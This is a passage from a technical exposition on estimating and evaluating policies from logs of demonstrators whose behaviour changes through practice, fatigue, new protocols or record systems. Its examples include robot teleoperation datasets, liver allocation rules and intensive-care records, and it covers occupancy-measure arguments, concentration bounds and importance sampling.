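| Day 2, last | 22.8 | 5.9 | 28.8 |
| Day 10, first | 21.3 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| Day 10, last | 21.3 | 5.9 | 27.2 |

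From the 30th can on day one to the last, the number of steps stays between 28.6 and 29.9. She is still learning but also getting tired, and the two effects nearly cancel, so anyone who sees only that day will conclude that she has stopped learning. The effects need not cancel in her actions, because a practised but tired operator may take as many steps as a fresh beginner but different ones, such as hesitating above the can where the beginner took a longer route around it. A flat curve of completion times is therefore poor evidence of a stationary policy.

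No amount of data from day one could separate the effects of practice and fatigue, because within a single session the number of cans so far and the time since the last break are the same variable, k. You can add any function of k to the practice effect and subtract it from the fatigue effect, and the model will fit the log equally well. Strong assumptions about the shapes of the effects, such as a power law for practice and a straight line for fatigue, would produce an answer, but it would depend on those assumptions.

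A second day helps separate practice from fatigue because the operator recovers overnight but keeps what she has learned. If fatigue takes the same course every day, the difference between the 50th can on day one and the 50th can on day two is due to practice alone. The drop from 29.9 steps on the last can of day one to 24.0 on the first can of day two is almost entirely recovery, since only one can's worth of practice lies between them. In the model, practice also matters less relative to fatigue over time. From day two onwards, practice removes 2.7 steps in total, while fatigue adds 5.9 every afternoon. For a power-law learner, discarding the first day's data would remove most of the learning effect but leave the daily change from fatigue.

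A night's rest does more than relieve fatigue. People may forget a little and need to warm up in the morning, or they may return more skilled than they left, because sleep helps consolidate motor skills. These effects are hard to tell apart in the button-pressing study by Sakr and colleagues, where participants gave three rounds of demonstrations in one session and three more one to three days later. Policies trained on the second session's rounds succeeded significantly more often than policies trained on the first session's, but the three rounds within each session did not differ significantly.

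Sakr and colleagues attribute the jump to consolidation, and had scheduled the sessions on separate days to allow for it. The pattern would look the same if people learned steadily during each session but fatigue roughly cancelled the improvement until they rested. They may also have improved within each session by too little to detect with 24 people. Deciding between these explanations would require sessions of different lengths, or breaks without sleep in between, but the study used the same design for everyone.

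Order can confound comparisons across sessions, as it did for the parole boards. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, operators received a reference path to follow after their unguided trials. Within two more trials, success reached 85 per cent with one kind of path and 100 per cent with another. According to the paper, some of this may reflect growing familiarity with the controls, because the guided trials always came second. It is similarly hard to isolate the effect of practice in any log where the demonstrator gains experience while the task, the instructions or the equipment also change.

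## What happens when the instructions, tools or guidelines change during collection?

Even if a demonstrator never improves or tires, her log can be inconsistent because other people change her working conditions. For example, a supervisor may rewrite the instructions, engineers may replace a controller, or a hospital may buy new record-keeping software. Unlike the effects of practice and fatigue, these changes often have a known date, but they affect different parts of the guarantee and need different remedies.

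### Four kinds of change

Suppose after day five our operator's supervisor tells her to lift every can higher before moving it sideways. Her action probabilities change wherever the instruction applies, so she has a new behaviour policy, which also takes her to new states with the can high above the bins. In each state, the pooled estimate averages her old and new policies, weighted by how often she visited that state before and after the change.

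A new interface can have the same effect without any new instruction. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked three groups of six novices to put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand. The group that saw the hand in its real shape succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts. Another group, which saw only dots at the hand's joints and fingertips, with the thumb and index finger highlighted, succeeded in 441. The camera recording the training data showed the real hand every time, so its images couldn't explain why people acted differently. The groups were small and varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. More successes also didn't always make better training data. Policies trained on the highlighted-finger demonstrations had the lowest success rate of the three groups' policies when they observed the whole scene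 (46.3 per cent) and the highest when they observed the dots (57.3 per cent).

New controls are harder to classify. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Team AgiBot-World, 2025) describes a dataset of about a million robot recordings, collected with two control systems. With the virtual-reality controller, operators could put the robot's hand into only a few preset gestures, while the motion-capture system passed on individual finger movements. If the log stores the robot's finger movements as actions, switching between these systems changes the behaviour policy. If it stores the operator's hand movements, the same action now has a different result, so the environment has changed. Adding a sensor that feeds only the log changes neither the policy nor the environment, but the same situation may then be recorded as a different state.

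The supervisor could also change the mix of tasks. In *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026), most demonstrations started with the robot's arms in a home position, but operators started several hundred from poses where earlier trained policies had got stuck. If an operator acted exactly as before in every state, the ratio of counts would still be right, and there would be more data in states she rarely reached. However, the episodes would not be identically distributed, and the log's visits would no longer match her occupancy from the home position, which the proof compares them with.

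*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a task mix that changed by design. Operators chose tasks from a daily sheet, dropped each one after 50 episodes, and proposed new ones. Because of this, nobody can compare how they handled a dropped task early and late in the project. If a log like this didn't record the task, a change of task would look like a change in the operators' policy.

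Finally, engineers may change how they record actions. If they switch the log from centimetres to millimetres without converting the old entries, the same movement will be logged as 2 before the switch and 20 after it. The pooled estimate will then describe an operator whose movements are sometimes ten times as large as at other times.

| Change | Behaviour policy | States visited | Environment | Labels |
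|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or guideline | Yes | Yes, as a consequence | No | No |
| Interface or sensors | Yes, if it changes what people see or can do | Yes, if the policy changes | Yes, if the log stores hand commands and the controls change | Yes, if a logged sensor changes |
| Mix of tasks or patients | No, if the state identifies the case | Yes | Only if new tasks bring new rewards or dynamics | No |
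| Recording of actions | No | No | No | Yes |

### Liver allocation since 2002

Donated livers are scarce, so transplant systems rank patients. *The Optimum Level of MELD to Minimize the Mortality* explains that the older system ranked them by combining time on the waiting list with a rough grading of their condition. In February 2002 the United States replaced it with MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which uses blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying soon without a transplant.

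In a log of allocations, the state would describe the liver and the candidates, and the action would be the choice of recipient. Suppose one patient has waited three years in stable condition, and another joined the list last month and is close to death. Suppose also that the old system chose the long-waiting patient in 70 per cent of such cases and MELD does so in 5 per cent. If the log has equal numbers of these cases from each period, pooling them gives an estimate of 37.5 per cent, which is neither system's rate.

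Waiting-list mortality also fell after the change. *The Optimum Level of MELD* reports a 3.5 per cent reduction in the US, with no change in early survival after transplantation. The drop was larger at the European centre in *Experience Since MELD Implementation*, from 18 per cent in the year before MELD to 10 per cent in the year after. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other improvements in care may account for part of the difference.

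In Germany, MELD also changed who joined the list. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that centres listed fewer of the healthier patients after the switch, partly because organs were scarce. Mortality per year on the list therefore looks too high in the later period, since the people on it were sicker to begin with. A comparison of death rates before and after the switch can't separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of the change in patients.

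The US rules have continued to change since 2002. In June 2013 the network began offering livers across a wider region to patients with a MELD score of at least 35. *Effects of the Share 35 Rule on Waitlist and Liver Transplantation Outcomes* reviews early evaluations, which found no overall fall in waiting-list mortality over two years, but a fall in 90-day mortality from 66 to 59 per cent among those sickest patients. A rule like this changes the policy mainly in states that include a very sick candidate. *Exploring Disease-Specific Waitlist Outcomes in Simultaneous Liver-Kidney Transplantation* lists further changes in January 2016, February 2020 and July 2023. A log from 2001 to the present would contain at least six versions of the rules.

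Even an exact date may not identify the version. *The Impact of the Introduction of MELD* (Chaib, Massad and colleagues, 2014) reports that waiting time remained the main criterion in the Brazilian state of São Paulo until 15 July 2006. An international log would therefore contain two rules in force on the same day, and analysts would need both the date and the place to know which one applied.

### A new record system in the MIMIC database

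MIMIC-III is a widely used database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. Researchers have used it to train sepsis-treatment policies with reinforcement learning. In 2008 the hospital switched its record software from CareVue to MetaVision, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045, so a model that had learned to use item 211 would get no heart rates from the new records.

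Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much such changes harm a model's predictions. They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

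With the raw codes, the AUROC of a random forest, a standard method, fell by as much as 0.29 from the first test year. Nestor and colleagues then had experts merge the 181 measurements into 68 clinical groups that covered both systems, and the largest fall shrank to 0.06. So most of the loss came from the codes rather than from changes in patients or medicine. Mixing all the years together in the training and test data hid this problem. The random forest with raw codes scored 0.82 on the mixed data, but averaged only 0.76 when trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

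These models predicted deaths, not clinicians' decisions, so the results don't measure how much treatment changed. But the same labels would cause problems for an estimated baseline. Suppose clinicians chose one dose ten times in the same state, five times under each record system. If each system names the state differently, both versions fall below SPIBB's threshold of 7 samples, and the algorithm must copy the estimated baseline, although merging the data would have let it choose. In the earlier 50-state example, giving every state two names would also raise the added loss from about 22 to 31.

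Merging the codes can also remove information about when patients were treated. To protect privacy, the public version of MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200, so users can't put patients in order of treatment. Users can still tell from the codes whether a record comes from before or after the switch. Someone who merges the codes and discards the originals recovers the sample size but loses the only general marker of time, which she would need if treatment had also changed.

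### Robot teams that revise their own protocol

Robot researchers often change their instructions because a policy trained on the first recordings behaves badly. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 10,563 episodes in which a person and a remotely controlled robot share a workspace. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, operators stopped the robot in place when the person came close. Policies trained on these recordings frequently collided with people. The team then told the operators to pull the robot's arms back, and newly trained policies learned to move out of the way.

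In tasks where a person points at an object, she originally pointed immediately after the spoken instruction, and the trained robot began to move before she had pointed. The team then randomised the delay before pointing, up to 30 seconds, and after that the trained robot waited for as long as four minutes. This changed the environment for the robot operator, who responds partly to what the other person does.

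A third revision affects the Markov part of the assumption. Operators knew the order of the subtasks, so they could start the next one from memory before their partner gave a cue. The protocol now requires them to act only on what they have just seen and forbids signals that the recording doesn't capture. Their behaviour should therefore depend more closely on the logged state, although they can still remember earlier steps.

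Song and colleagues say only that these changes happened while the dataset was being developed. If the early waste-sorting episodes were pooled with later ones, the estimated baseline policy would sometimes stop and sometimes retreat when a person came near. A new policy would then have to match a baseline that includes the behaviour the team was trying to remove.

The AgiBot team describes a similar cycle of collecting a few demonstrations, training a policy, watching it work and revising the protocol. Its robots paused for too long before starting to move, and annotators had also noticed too much idle time in the recordings. The team revised the protocol and deleted idle frames afterwards. Only the revised protocol can change how operators act, but deleting frames also changes the estimated baseline. In the earlier example of an operator who hovers for ten steps before each grasp, deleting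 the waits would raise her estimated probability of grasping from 1/11 to 1, so the estimated baseline would grasp without hovering first.

### Why a known date helps

If a change takes effect overnight and the log records the date, engineers can split the log at that date. If nothing else changed the operator's behaviour, each part then has one behaviour policy, and the theorem of Simão and colleagues can apply to either part. But each part has fewer episodes, which increases the added loss. If 600 of the operator's 1,000 episodes come after the change, using only those multiplies the added loss by 1.3.

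Gradual drift has no such point at which to split the log. Suppose, again for illustration, that the operator's probability of lifting the can high in some state goes from 0.2 to 0.8. If it jumps at episode 500, the second half of the log gives an estimate of 0.8, apart from sampling error. If it rises steadily over all 1,000 episodes, the second half gives 0.65, which is 0.15 below where she ended. The last quarter gives 0.725, which halves the gap but uses half as many episodes. Reducing the error further means using even fewer episodes.

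Knowing the date of a change also makes it easier to find the cause of a difference in the data. Our operator's skill barely changes between the last few cans before a new instruction and the first few after it, so a sudden difference probably comes from the instruction. But supervisors tend to introduce changes in the morning, when she has just recovered from the previous day's fatigue. In the previous section's model of practice and fatigue, she would need about six fewer steps on the first can of day six than on the last can of day five, even without a new instruction. Comparing mornings with mornings avoids attributing this recovery to the instruction.

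When guidance changes often, sudden changes in how operators behave are hard to distinguish from gradual drift. The *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) team checks a random sample of recordings after each day and sends the operators a report of any problems. The system in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* gives the operator written feedback after every episode. With feedback that frequent, every episode could be recorded under different guidance, even if the log contains the exact time of each piece of advice.

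### When behaviour doesn't follow the official date

An operator can follow a new instruction on the next can, but new guidelines take longer to spread among thousands of clinicians. Blood-sugar control in intensive care is an example. In 2001, a trial in Leuven, Belgium, suggested that keeping patients' blood sugar within a narrow, low range saved lives. In March 2009, a larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that doing so increased mortality.

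*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) followed 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive-care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2 per cent of admissions had tightly controlled blood sugar on the first day. Afterwards that share grew by a relative 1.7 per cent each quarter. If that growth compounds, the share reaches only about 28 per cent after seven years. NICE-SUGAR produced no change in the share, although cases of dangerously low blood sugar immediately fell by 22 per cent. Splitting this log in March 2009, when NICE-SUGAR was published, would separate two periods with much the same rate of tight control and leave years of drift in the earlier one.

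MIMIC-III covers the same years. If the Boston hospital followed the national pattern, a pooled estimate of its insulin treatment would average over the same slow rise. The hospital also switched record software only months before NICE-SUGAR.

Uptake is slow partly because a published trial doesn't by itself change anyone's routine. Each unit has to accept the evidence, write its own protocol and train its staff, and units do this at different times. Even if each unit switched overnight, the national average would rise gradually, so apparent drift in a pooled log can consist of many abrupt changes in individual units. Caution slows uptake further. According to ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015), a commentary on the study recommended phasing in new practices gradually while waiting for more evidence. A gradual phase-in may well be good for patients,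 but it makes the behaviour policy harder to estimate.

Clinicians may also adopt only part of a new guideline, or believe they follow it when they mostly don't. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022), which infers changing priorities from transplant decisions, gives the hypothetical case of a guideline that promotes two factors when clinicians adopt only one. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* (Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues, 2013) cites a German study in which 65 per cent of units believed they practised tight control for sepsis, but only 6 per cent of patients were in the target range. In the paper's own data from 49 units, none had adopted tight control before the NICE-SUGAR trial, so there was little to reverse afterwards. Average blood sugar rose from 7.96 to 8.03 mmol/L, which was statistically significant with 176,505 patients but hardly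 matters clinically.

Within a single hospital, some practices change abruptly and others drift. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* examined 1,150 admissions for septic shock in London between 2005 and 2013. Clinicians stopped using activated protein C when a new trial appeared and the manufacturer withdrew the drug, but average blood sugar had already been rising gradually before the NICE-SUGAR trial. A guideline, unlike a drug withdrawal, leaves the old action available, and clinicians may start to abandon it before the official evidence arrives.

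Kaukonen and colleagues left out the four months around the publication of NICE-SUGAR and compared the two years on either side. A gap like this can exclude a short adjustment period, but it would not have excluded the seven-year rise that Niven and colleagues found in the United States.

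## What does a single policy fitted to a changing demonstrator stand for?

Dividing one count by another gives a pooled estimate of the policy even when the log mixes a beginner with an expert, or an old protocol with its replacement. With the right counts, the estimated policy's performance equals the demonstrator's average over the whole log, up to sampling error, although the policy may behave in ways that she never did.

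### Averaging visits

Suppose the operator follows policy π_i in episode i, and every episode starts from the same position in the same environment. Let d_i(x,a) be the occupancy of π_i, and let d_i(x) be the sum of d_i(x,a) over the actions a in state x.

1. Write down where visits come from. An episode either starts in a state or arrives there from the previous step, so for every state x′

   d_i(x′) = μ(x′) + γ · Σ d_i(x,a) · P(x′|x,a)

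   where μ(x′) is the probability of starting in x′, P(x′|x,a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to x′, and the sum runs over all state-action pairs. These are the flow equations.

2. Average them over the N episodes. Since μ and P never change and the equations are linear, the average occupancy d̄ = (1/N) Σ d_i satisfies the same equations.

3. Read a policy off the average: π̄(a|x) = d̄(x,a)/d̄(x), with arbitrary probabilities in states that nobody visits. Putting d̄(x)·π̄(a|x) in place of d̄(x,a) turns the averaged equations into the flow equations of someone who follows π̄ throughout.

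4. Check that those equations have only one solution. If there were two, the gap between them would have to equal its own continuation one step later, which is smaller by at least the factor γ, so the gap must be zero. Hence π̄ has occupancy d̄.

5. Convert to returns. Performance is the sum of occupancy times average reward, so ρ(π̄) = (1/N) Σ ρ(π_i).

*Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) takes a standard result from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook that any non-negative solution of the flow equations is the occupancy of the policy given by the ratio in step 3. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* state a version that also covers policies with memory, so the result deals with both halves of the fixed-rule assumption. For example, the operator who always hovers for ten steps before grasping has a memoryless counterpart that also hovers for ten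 steps on average, though rarely for exactly ten. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) is motivated partly by policies that are updated online, a case close to that of a person who learns on the job.

You can check the result by hand with an invented example that keeps only the last stage of the task, with the gripper above the can. At each step the operator either waits or closes the gripper, and closing it ends the episode with a reward of 1. She closes it with probability 0.1 per step in the first half of the log and 0.5 in the second half. With γ = 0.95, a policy that closes with probability p has a return of p/(1 − 0.95(1 − p)).

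| Policy | Probability of closing | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Early operator | 0.100 | 0.690 |
| Late operator | 0.500 | 0.952 |
| Mean of the two returns | – | 0.821 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.300 | 0.896 |
| Ratio of plain counts | 0.167 | 0.800 |
| Ratio of discounted visits, π̄ | 0.187 | 0.821 |

An unweighted average of the operator's early and late action probabilities gives a policy with a higher return than her mean return, because it ignores that she needs an average of ten steps per episode above the can early in data collection and two late in it. Weighting each version of her by its discounted visits to that state gives exactly the mean return.

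### Plain counts and discounted counts

Simão and colleagues estimate the policy from plain counts, which give a visit at step 40 the same weight as a visit at step 0. In the discounted occupancy, the visit at step 40 has 0.95^40, or about 0.13, times the weight of the visit at step 0. If the demonstrator follows one fixed Markov policy, either weighting recovers it with enough data, because her action probabilities in a given state are the same at every step. If her policy changes, the weighting determines how much each version of it contributes to the estimate.

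In the table the resulting error is small, 0.800 instead of 0.821, but it can be much larger for individual states. Suppose the operator passes through some state once per episode, at step 40 in the early half of the log and at step 10 in the late half. The operator chooses the right action there with probability 0.2 in the early half and 0.8 in the late half. Plain counts give 0.50, while discounted counts give 0.69 because visits in the late half of the log come earlier in the episode and so get more weight. Collecting more data under the same conditions would not change this gap.

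Weighting each logged visit by γ^t corrects this, and it needs only the step number that each record already carries. The estimate becomes noisier in states that people reach late in an episode, because every visit there has a small weight. For an undiscounted success rate, the plain counts are the right choice, provided that every episode ends. *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) extends the equivalence to continuous states and actions, but gives cases where it fails because the expected number of visits is infinite.

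When episodes have a fixed length, as when a supervisor stops every attempt after two minutes, the matching policy may have to depend on the step within the episode. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) proves that every feasible table of visits per step comes from exactly one policy of this kind, ignoring what the policy would do in states it can't reach.

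### Two ways the average can mislead

The first trouble is with the promise itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator's success rate rises evenly from 0.60 to 0.90 over the log. Her average is 0.75. A new policy certified to perform within 0.05 of that average may succeed only 70 per cent of the time, which is 0.20 below what she achieves by the end. Nothing has gone wrong in the proof. The hospital or warehouse that reads "at most 0.05 worse than the operator", however, will probably think of the operator it employs now. (Which version of her it ought to compare with is a separate question.)

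How much this matters depends on the shape of the learning curve. If her success rate starts at 0.60 and approaches 0.90 along a power law with β = 0.5, her average over 1,000 cans is 0.88 and her final rate is 0.89, so the same certificate leaves a shortfall of about 0.06. The shortfall is larger when she improves slowly and steadily. If an operator instead declines evenly from 0.90 to 0.60, the error is in the other direction, and the certificate requires the new policy to reach 0.70, which is above her final rate of 0.60.

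A different problem appears inside individual states. Consider a recovery state, such as a can lying on its side after a missed grasp. Suppose the operator visits it ten times per episode early in the log and twice per episode late, and takes the correct action in 40 per cent of the early visits and 90 per cent of the late ones. With equally many early and late episodes, the pooled rate from plain counts is

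(10 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9) / (10 + 2) = 0.48

and not the 0.65 one gets by averaging 0.4 and 0.9. Her early self supplies ten of every twelve visits because she was bad at the task and kept ending up there. To bring the pooled rate up to 0.65, the log would need five late episodes for every early one.

States like this matter most when a robot has just made a mistake, and they are where the beginner's share of the pooled data is highest. In states that only a skilled operator reaches, the pooled estimate reflects almost only the expert's actions. The estimate is therefore a composite whose skill varies from state to state. Its average return still matches the demonstrator's because the visits that pull the rate down to 0.48 also count toward the demonstrator's average.

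The composite policy π̄ matches the operator's average visits and average return, but the spread of outcomes can be quite different. In the example of waiting above the can, the early operator is still hovering after 20 steps in 12 per cent of episodes and the late operator almost never is, which averages to 6 per cent over the log. A robot that follows π̄ is still hovering after 20 steps in only 1.6 per cent of episodes. This averaging result therefore can't support a guarantee about the worst outcomes, such as a limit on very long delays.

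The matching policy also depends on where episodes start, as *The Fundamental Theorem* stresses. With a mix of starting positions, the pooled estimate matches the demonstrator's average return over the mix, but not necessarily the return from each position. The matching policy π̄ also assigns probabilities to actions. If the operator passed an obstacle on the left before a change of instructions and on the right afterwards, π̄ goes left in some episodes and right in others. A neural network trained to output a single average movement would steer straight at the obstacle, and its return could be far below the average return of the two behaviours.

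### A concentration lemma for a changing demonstrator

The argument so far uses expected visits, but a real log contains only a sample. The published proof needs the log's observed discounted visits, d_D, to be close to the occupancy of the one true policy. The derivation below, which is original and unpublished, replaces that occupancy with the average d̄ and allows for an operator who learns from earlier episodes.

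1. Pick a set E of state-action pairs, and let Y_i be the share of episode i's discounted visits that fall in E. It always lies between 0 and 1. (As in the original proof, an episode's visits must sum to 1/(1 − γ), so an episode that has ended counts as staying in a final state with no reward.)

2. Fix everything that happened before episode i, including yesterday's failures and whatever the operator learned from them. Given that past, the expected value of Y_i is (1 − γ)·d_i(E), where d_i is the occupancy of the policy she brings to the episode.

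3. The differences Y_i − (1 − γ)·d_i(E) therefore have mean zero given the past. Their running total is a martingale, the mathematician's model of a fair game. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a total can stray without requiring independence. It needs only that each difference stays within an interval of known length, here 1. The chance that the average difference reaches ε/2 is at most exp(−Nε²/2).

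4. Add up the chances for all possible sets, leaving out the empty and the full one:

   P( (1 − γ) · ‖d̄ − d_D‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^(|X||A|) − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2)

   where ‖·‖₁ is the summed absolute difference.

The right-hand side is the same as in the original lemma, so a changing demonstrator does not weaken the result at this step. However, the meaning of the centre, d̄, changes. If the operator learns from what happens to her, d̄ depends on how the ten days went. It averages the policies she actually followed, which is arguably what we want to know about a particular log.

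The next step of the published proof, which bounds the distance between the estimate's occupancy and d_D, rests on an informal argument about correlation. This step can be proved with γ^t-weighted counts, and the derivation here is again original. Like the published proof, it assumes a single starting state. The weighted estimate π̂ reproduces the log's action shares exactly, so its occupancy can differ from d_D only because of chance in the environment.

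Insert d_D into the flow equations, and for each state x′ they miss by an amount e(x′). This is the average over episodes of the terms γ^(t+1) · [1(x_(t+1) = x′) − P(x′|x_t,a_t)], summed over steps, where 1(·) equals 1 if the next state is x′ and 0 otherwise. Each term has mean zero given the past, whoever chose the action, and stays within an interval of length γ^(t+1). The martingale inequality therefore applies once more, this time over single steps and over all sets of states. Finally, one surplus visit can cause at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) visits in total, so with probability at least 1 − δ′

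‖d^π̂ − d_D‖₁ ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)) · sqrt( (|X| log 2 + log(1/δ′)) / (2N(1 − γ²)) )

For the coarse model of the operator's task used earlier, this comes to about 17, compared with 11 in the published argument. The total added loss rises from about 22 to about 28. Neither number is useful in practice, but both bounds shrink to zero as episodes accumulate, so the pooled estimate does converge on the time-averaged demonstrator.

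The other half of the proof compares the new policy with the estimate, and it requires that the estimate could plausibly have produced the log. A composite of early and late behaviour could have produced the same average visits, but it would be very unlikely to produce all the slow episodes before all the fast ones. The comparison relies mainly on the environment model where actions are common, but where SPIBB copies the baseline because an action is rare, a guarantee for a changing demonstrator would need a new proof.

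### Why the model of the environment can survive

SPIBB's model of the environment describes only what happens after an action. If closing the gripper one centimetre off-centre has a 30% chance of tipping the can over on day one, it has the same chance on day ten, whatever the operator's reasons for closing it there. One model can therefore be fitted to early and late episodes together, even though they come from different policies. A change in the operator's policy can even help, because a beginner tries actions that an expert has given up, so the log includes both the beginner's actions and the expert's.

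The number of times an operator tries an action depends on how earlier tries turned out, and the usual error bounds don't account for this. If a new kind of grasp fails twice through bad luck and the operator never uses it again, its logged success rate stays at zero because there are no later attempts to correct it.

Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023) address this worry in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*. They allow the policy in each episode to depend in any way on all earlier episodes, and one of their motivating cases is a doctor who prescribes based on experience. They estimate a given policy's return by computing it in a model built from counts, much like SPIBB's model.

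Their proof replaces the real log with an equivalent imaginary machine that has one tape for each combination of step h, state s and action a. Each tape is filled with independent draws of the next state before data collection begins. Whenever the demonstrator takes action a in state s at step h, the machine reads the next entry on the matching tape. She can affect how many entries are read from each tape, for example by avoiding an action after an outcome she disliked, but she can't change the entries.

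If the demonstrator had read exactly 40 entries of a tape, their average would be that of 40 independent draws. But nobody knows in advance how many entries she will read, so Madhow and colleagues bound the error for every possible number from 1 to n at once, where n is the number of episodes. This puts an extra factor of n inside a logarithm. The resulting bound allows almost any kind of learning and is only modestly wider. In an illustrative calculation with 50 steps, 50 states, 4 actions, 1,000 episodes and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it widens by about 25 per cent.

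The resulting bound holds for all deterministic policies π at the same time. Up to constants and logarithms, the error in the estimated return is at most

Σ H · d_h^π(s,a) · sqrt( S / n_(h,s,a) )

where the sum runs over steps, states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, d_h^π(s,a) the probability that π visits the pair at step h, and n_(h,s,a) the number of logged visits. The behaviour policy doesn't appear in the formula at all. What matters is whether the log holds enough samples where the new policy will go.

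For a single policy chosen beforehand, Madhow and colleagues prove a sharper bound, whose main term replaces H·sqrt(S) with the spread of future returns across possible next states. Samples therefore help most where chance leads to very different futures, such as the moment the gripper closes. If the environment is deterministic, the error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. In the worst case, this bound is still looser than the best one for non-adaptive data by a factor of √H. One way to recover the best rate is to find the smallest number of samples that any action has in any state and step, and keep only that many of each, starting with the earliest. Madhow and colleagues don't much like this method, and for the operator who chose four actions 60, 35, 4 and 1 times in a state, it would mean discarding all but one sample of each.

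They also ran simulations in a toy environment with two states and two actions, using an exploration algorithm called UCB-VI as the demonstrator. For each of 10,000 logs of up to 1,000 episodes, they replayed the algorithm's sequence of policies to generate a second log, in which the policies no longer responded to the data. The errors were about the same size with both kinds of log. For a poor target policy, there were weak signs that adaptive logs lead to underestimates, as expected if a demonstrator abandons actions after bad luck, but the confidence intervals included zero. The test was small and used an artificial demonstrator, and people may abandon actions for different reasons than UCB-VI does.

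### Enough data on average is not enough

The bounds depend on the visits that actually occurred because it is not enough for the demonstrator to try every action often enough in expectation. Madhow and colleagues show this with a lower bound in the same paper, constructing a case where the demonstrator meets that condition and every possible estimator still fails.

In their example, each episode starts in state 1 and moves at random to state 2 or state 3, where the demonstrator goes left or right. She always goes left in the first episode. If that episode passes through state 2, she goes left in every later episode. Otherwise she alternates between left and right. On average over these two histories, she explores everything reasonably well. But in half of all possible logs she never goes right, and such a log is identical whether going right earns a reward of 1 or nothing. No estimate of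 the value of a policy that always goes right can then be close to the truth in both cases. For any estimator, there is a case where the error exceeds 1/2 with a probability of more than 1/4.

People form habits in a similar way. An operator whose first sideways grasp works may never try grasping from above, while a colleague with worse luck learns both. The average over operators would look well explored, but the first operator's log would still contain no grasps from above. SPIBB is fairly well protected here because it applies its threshold N_∧ to the number of samples in the log rather than the expected number, so it would leave the missing action at the baseline's probability.

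### When the same logged action is carried out differently

The tape argument assumes that everything written on a tape comes from one distribution. Fatigue can break this assumption. Suppose the log records each action only as "fast approach" or "slow approach", and an operator carries out both less precisely when she is tired. Her tiredness then affects what follows an action as well as which action she chooses, but the log doesn't record how tired she is.

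Here is an invented case with equally many fresh and tired attempts:

| | Fresh | Tired | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fast approach | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Success of slow approach | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Share of attempts with fast approach | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The slow approach is better by 0.05 in either condition. But in a model built from the whole log, it appears worse by 0.07, because the operator mostly used it when she was tired. An algorithm that relies on this model will choose the fast approach. More data of the same kind would make this mistake more certain, because both actions would exceed any sample-count threshold. SPIBB protects against errors caused by too few samples, so it does not prevent this one.

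The averaging result also fails if the transition probabilities differ between episodes. This is hard to notice because the average occupancy still satisfies a set of flow equations, but the transition probabilities in them are a visit-weighted mixture of fresh and tired. The pooled policy would earn the demonstrator's average return in that mixed environment. A robot works in a different one, because its own precision stays much the same all afternoon and may be better or worse than a person's at any time of day.

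Practice has the same effect in reverse, when an operator learns to carry out an approach more smoothly under the same label. A related difficulty arises in the example that motivates the work of Madhow and colleagues, a doctor who may base a prescription on a conversation with her patient as well as on her experience. Her experience doesn't undermine the tape argument, but the conversation does if it gives her information about the patient's prospects that the log doesn't record, because the patients who receive a drug then differ from those who don't in ways the log doesn't show.

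As with changes in speed, much depends on what the log records as an action. If it records the gripper's movements at every step, a clumsy approach appears as a different sequence of actions, and the change is one of policy, which averaging can handle. If it records only broad labels, or a drug and a dose without the care taken in giving it, part of the demonstrator's change ends up in the estimated environment, where neither the averaging result nor the tape argument applies.

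## When does ignoring the change bias the evaluation of a new policy?

A pooled estimate can reproduce the demonstrator's average return, but engineers usually want to know how a different policy would perform before deploying it. Many methods for predicting this divide by the behaviour policy's probabilities. If each episode contains a single decision, using the pooled estimate for those probabilities doesn't bias the result, and is often less noisy than using the demonstrator's true probabilities at each moment. With two or more decisions per episode, using the pooled estimate can cause an error that persists however much data the engineers collect.

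### How importance sampling evaluates a policy

Suppose the operator closes the gripper on 20 per cent of her visits to some state, and the new policy would close it on 60 per cent. The log then holds a third as many closings as the new policy would produce, so importance sampling counts each of them three times. The ratio 0.6/0.2 = 3 is the importance weight. Over an episode with several steps, the weights multiply:

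estimate = (1/N) · Σ G_i · Π [ π_new(a_t|x_t) / π_b(a_t|x_t) ]

where G_i is the return of episode i, the sum runs over the N episodes, and the product runs over the steps of each episode. The environment's own probabilities, such as the chance that a can tips over, are the same under both policies and cancel. The estimate is right on average as long as the demonstrator sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take.

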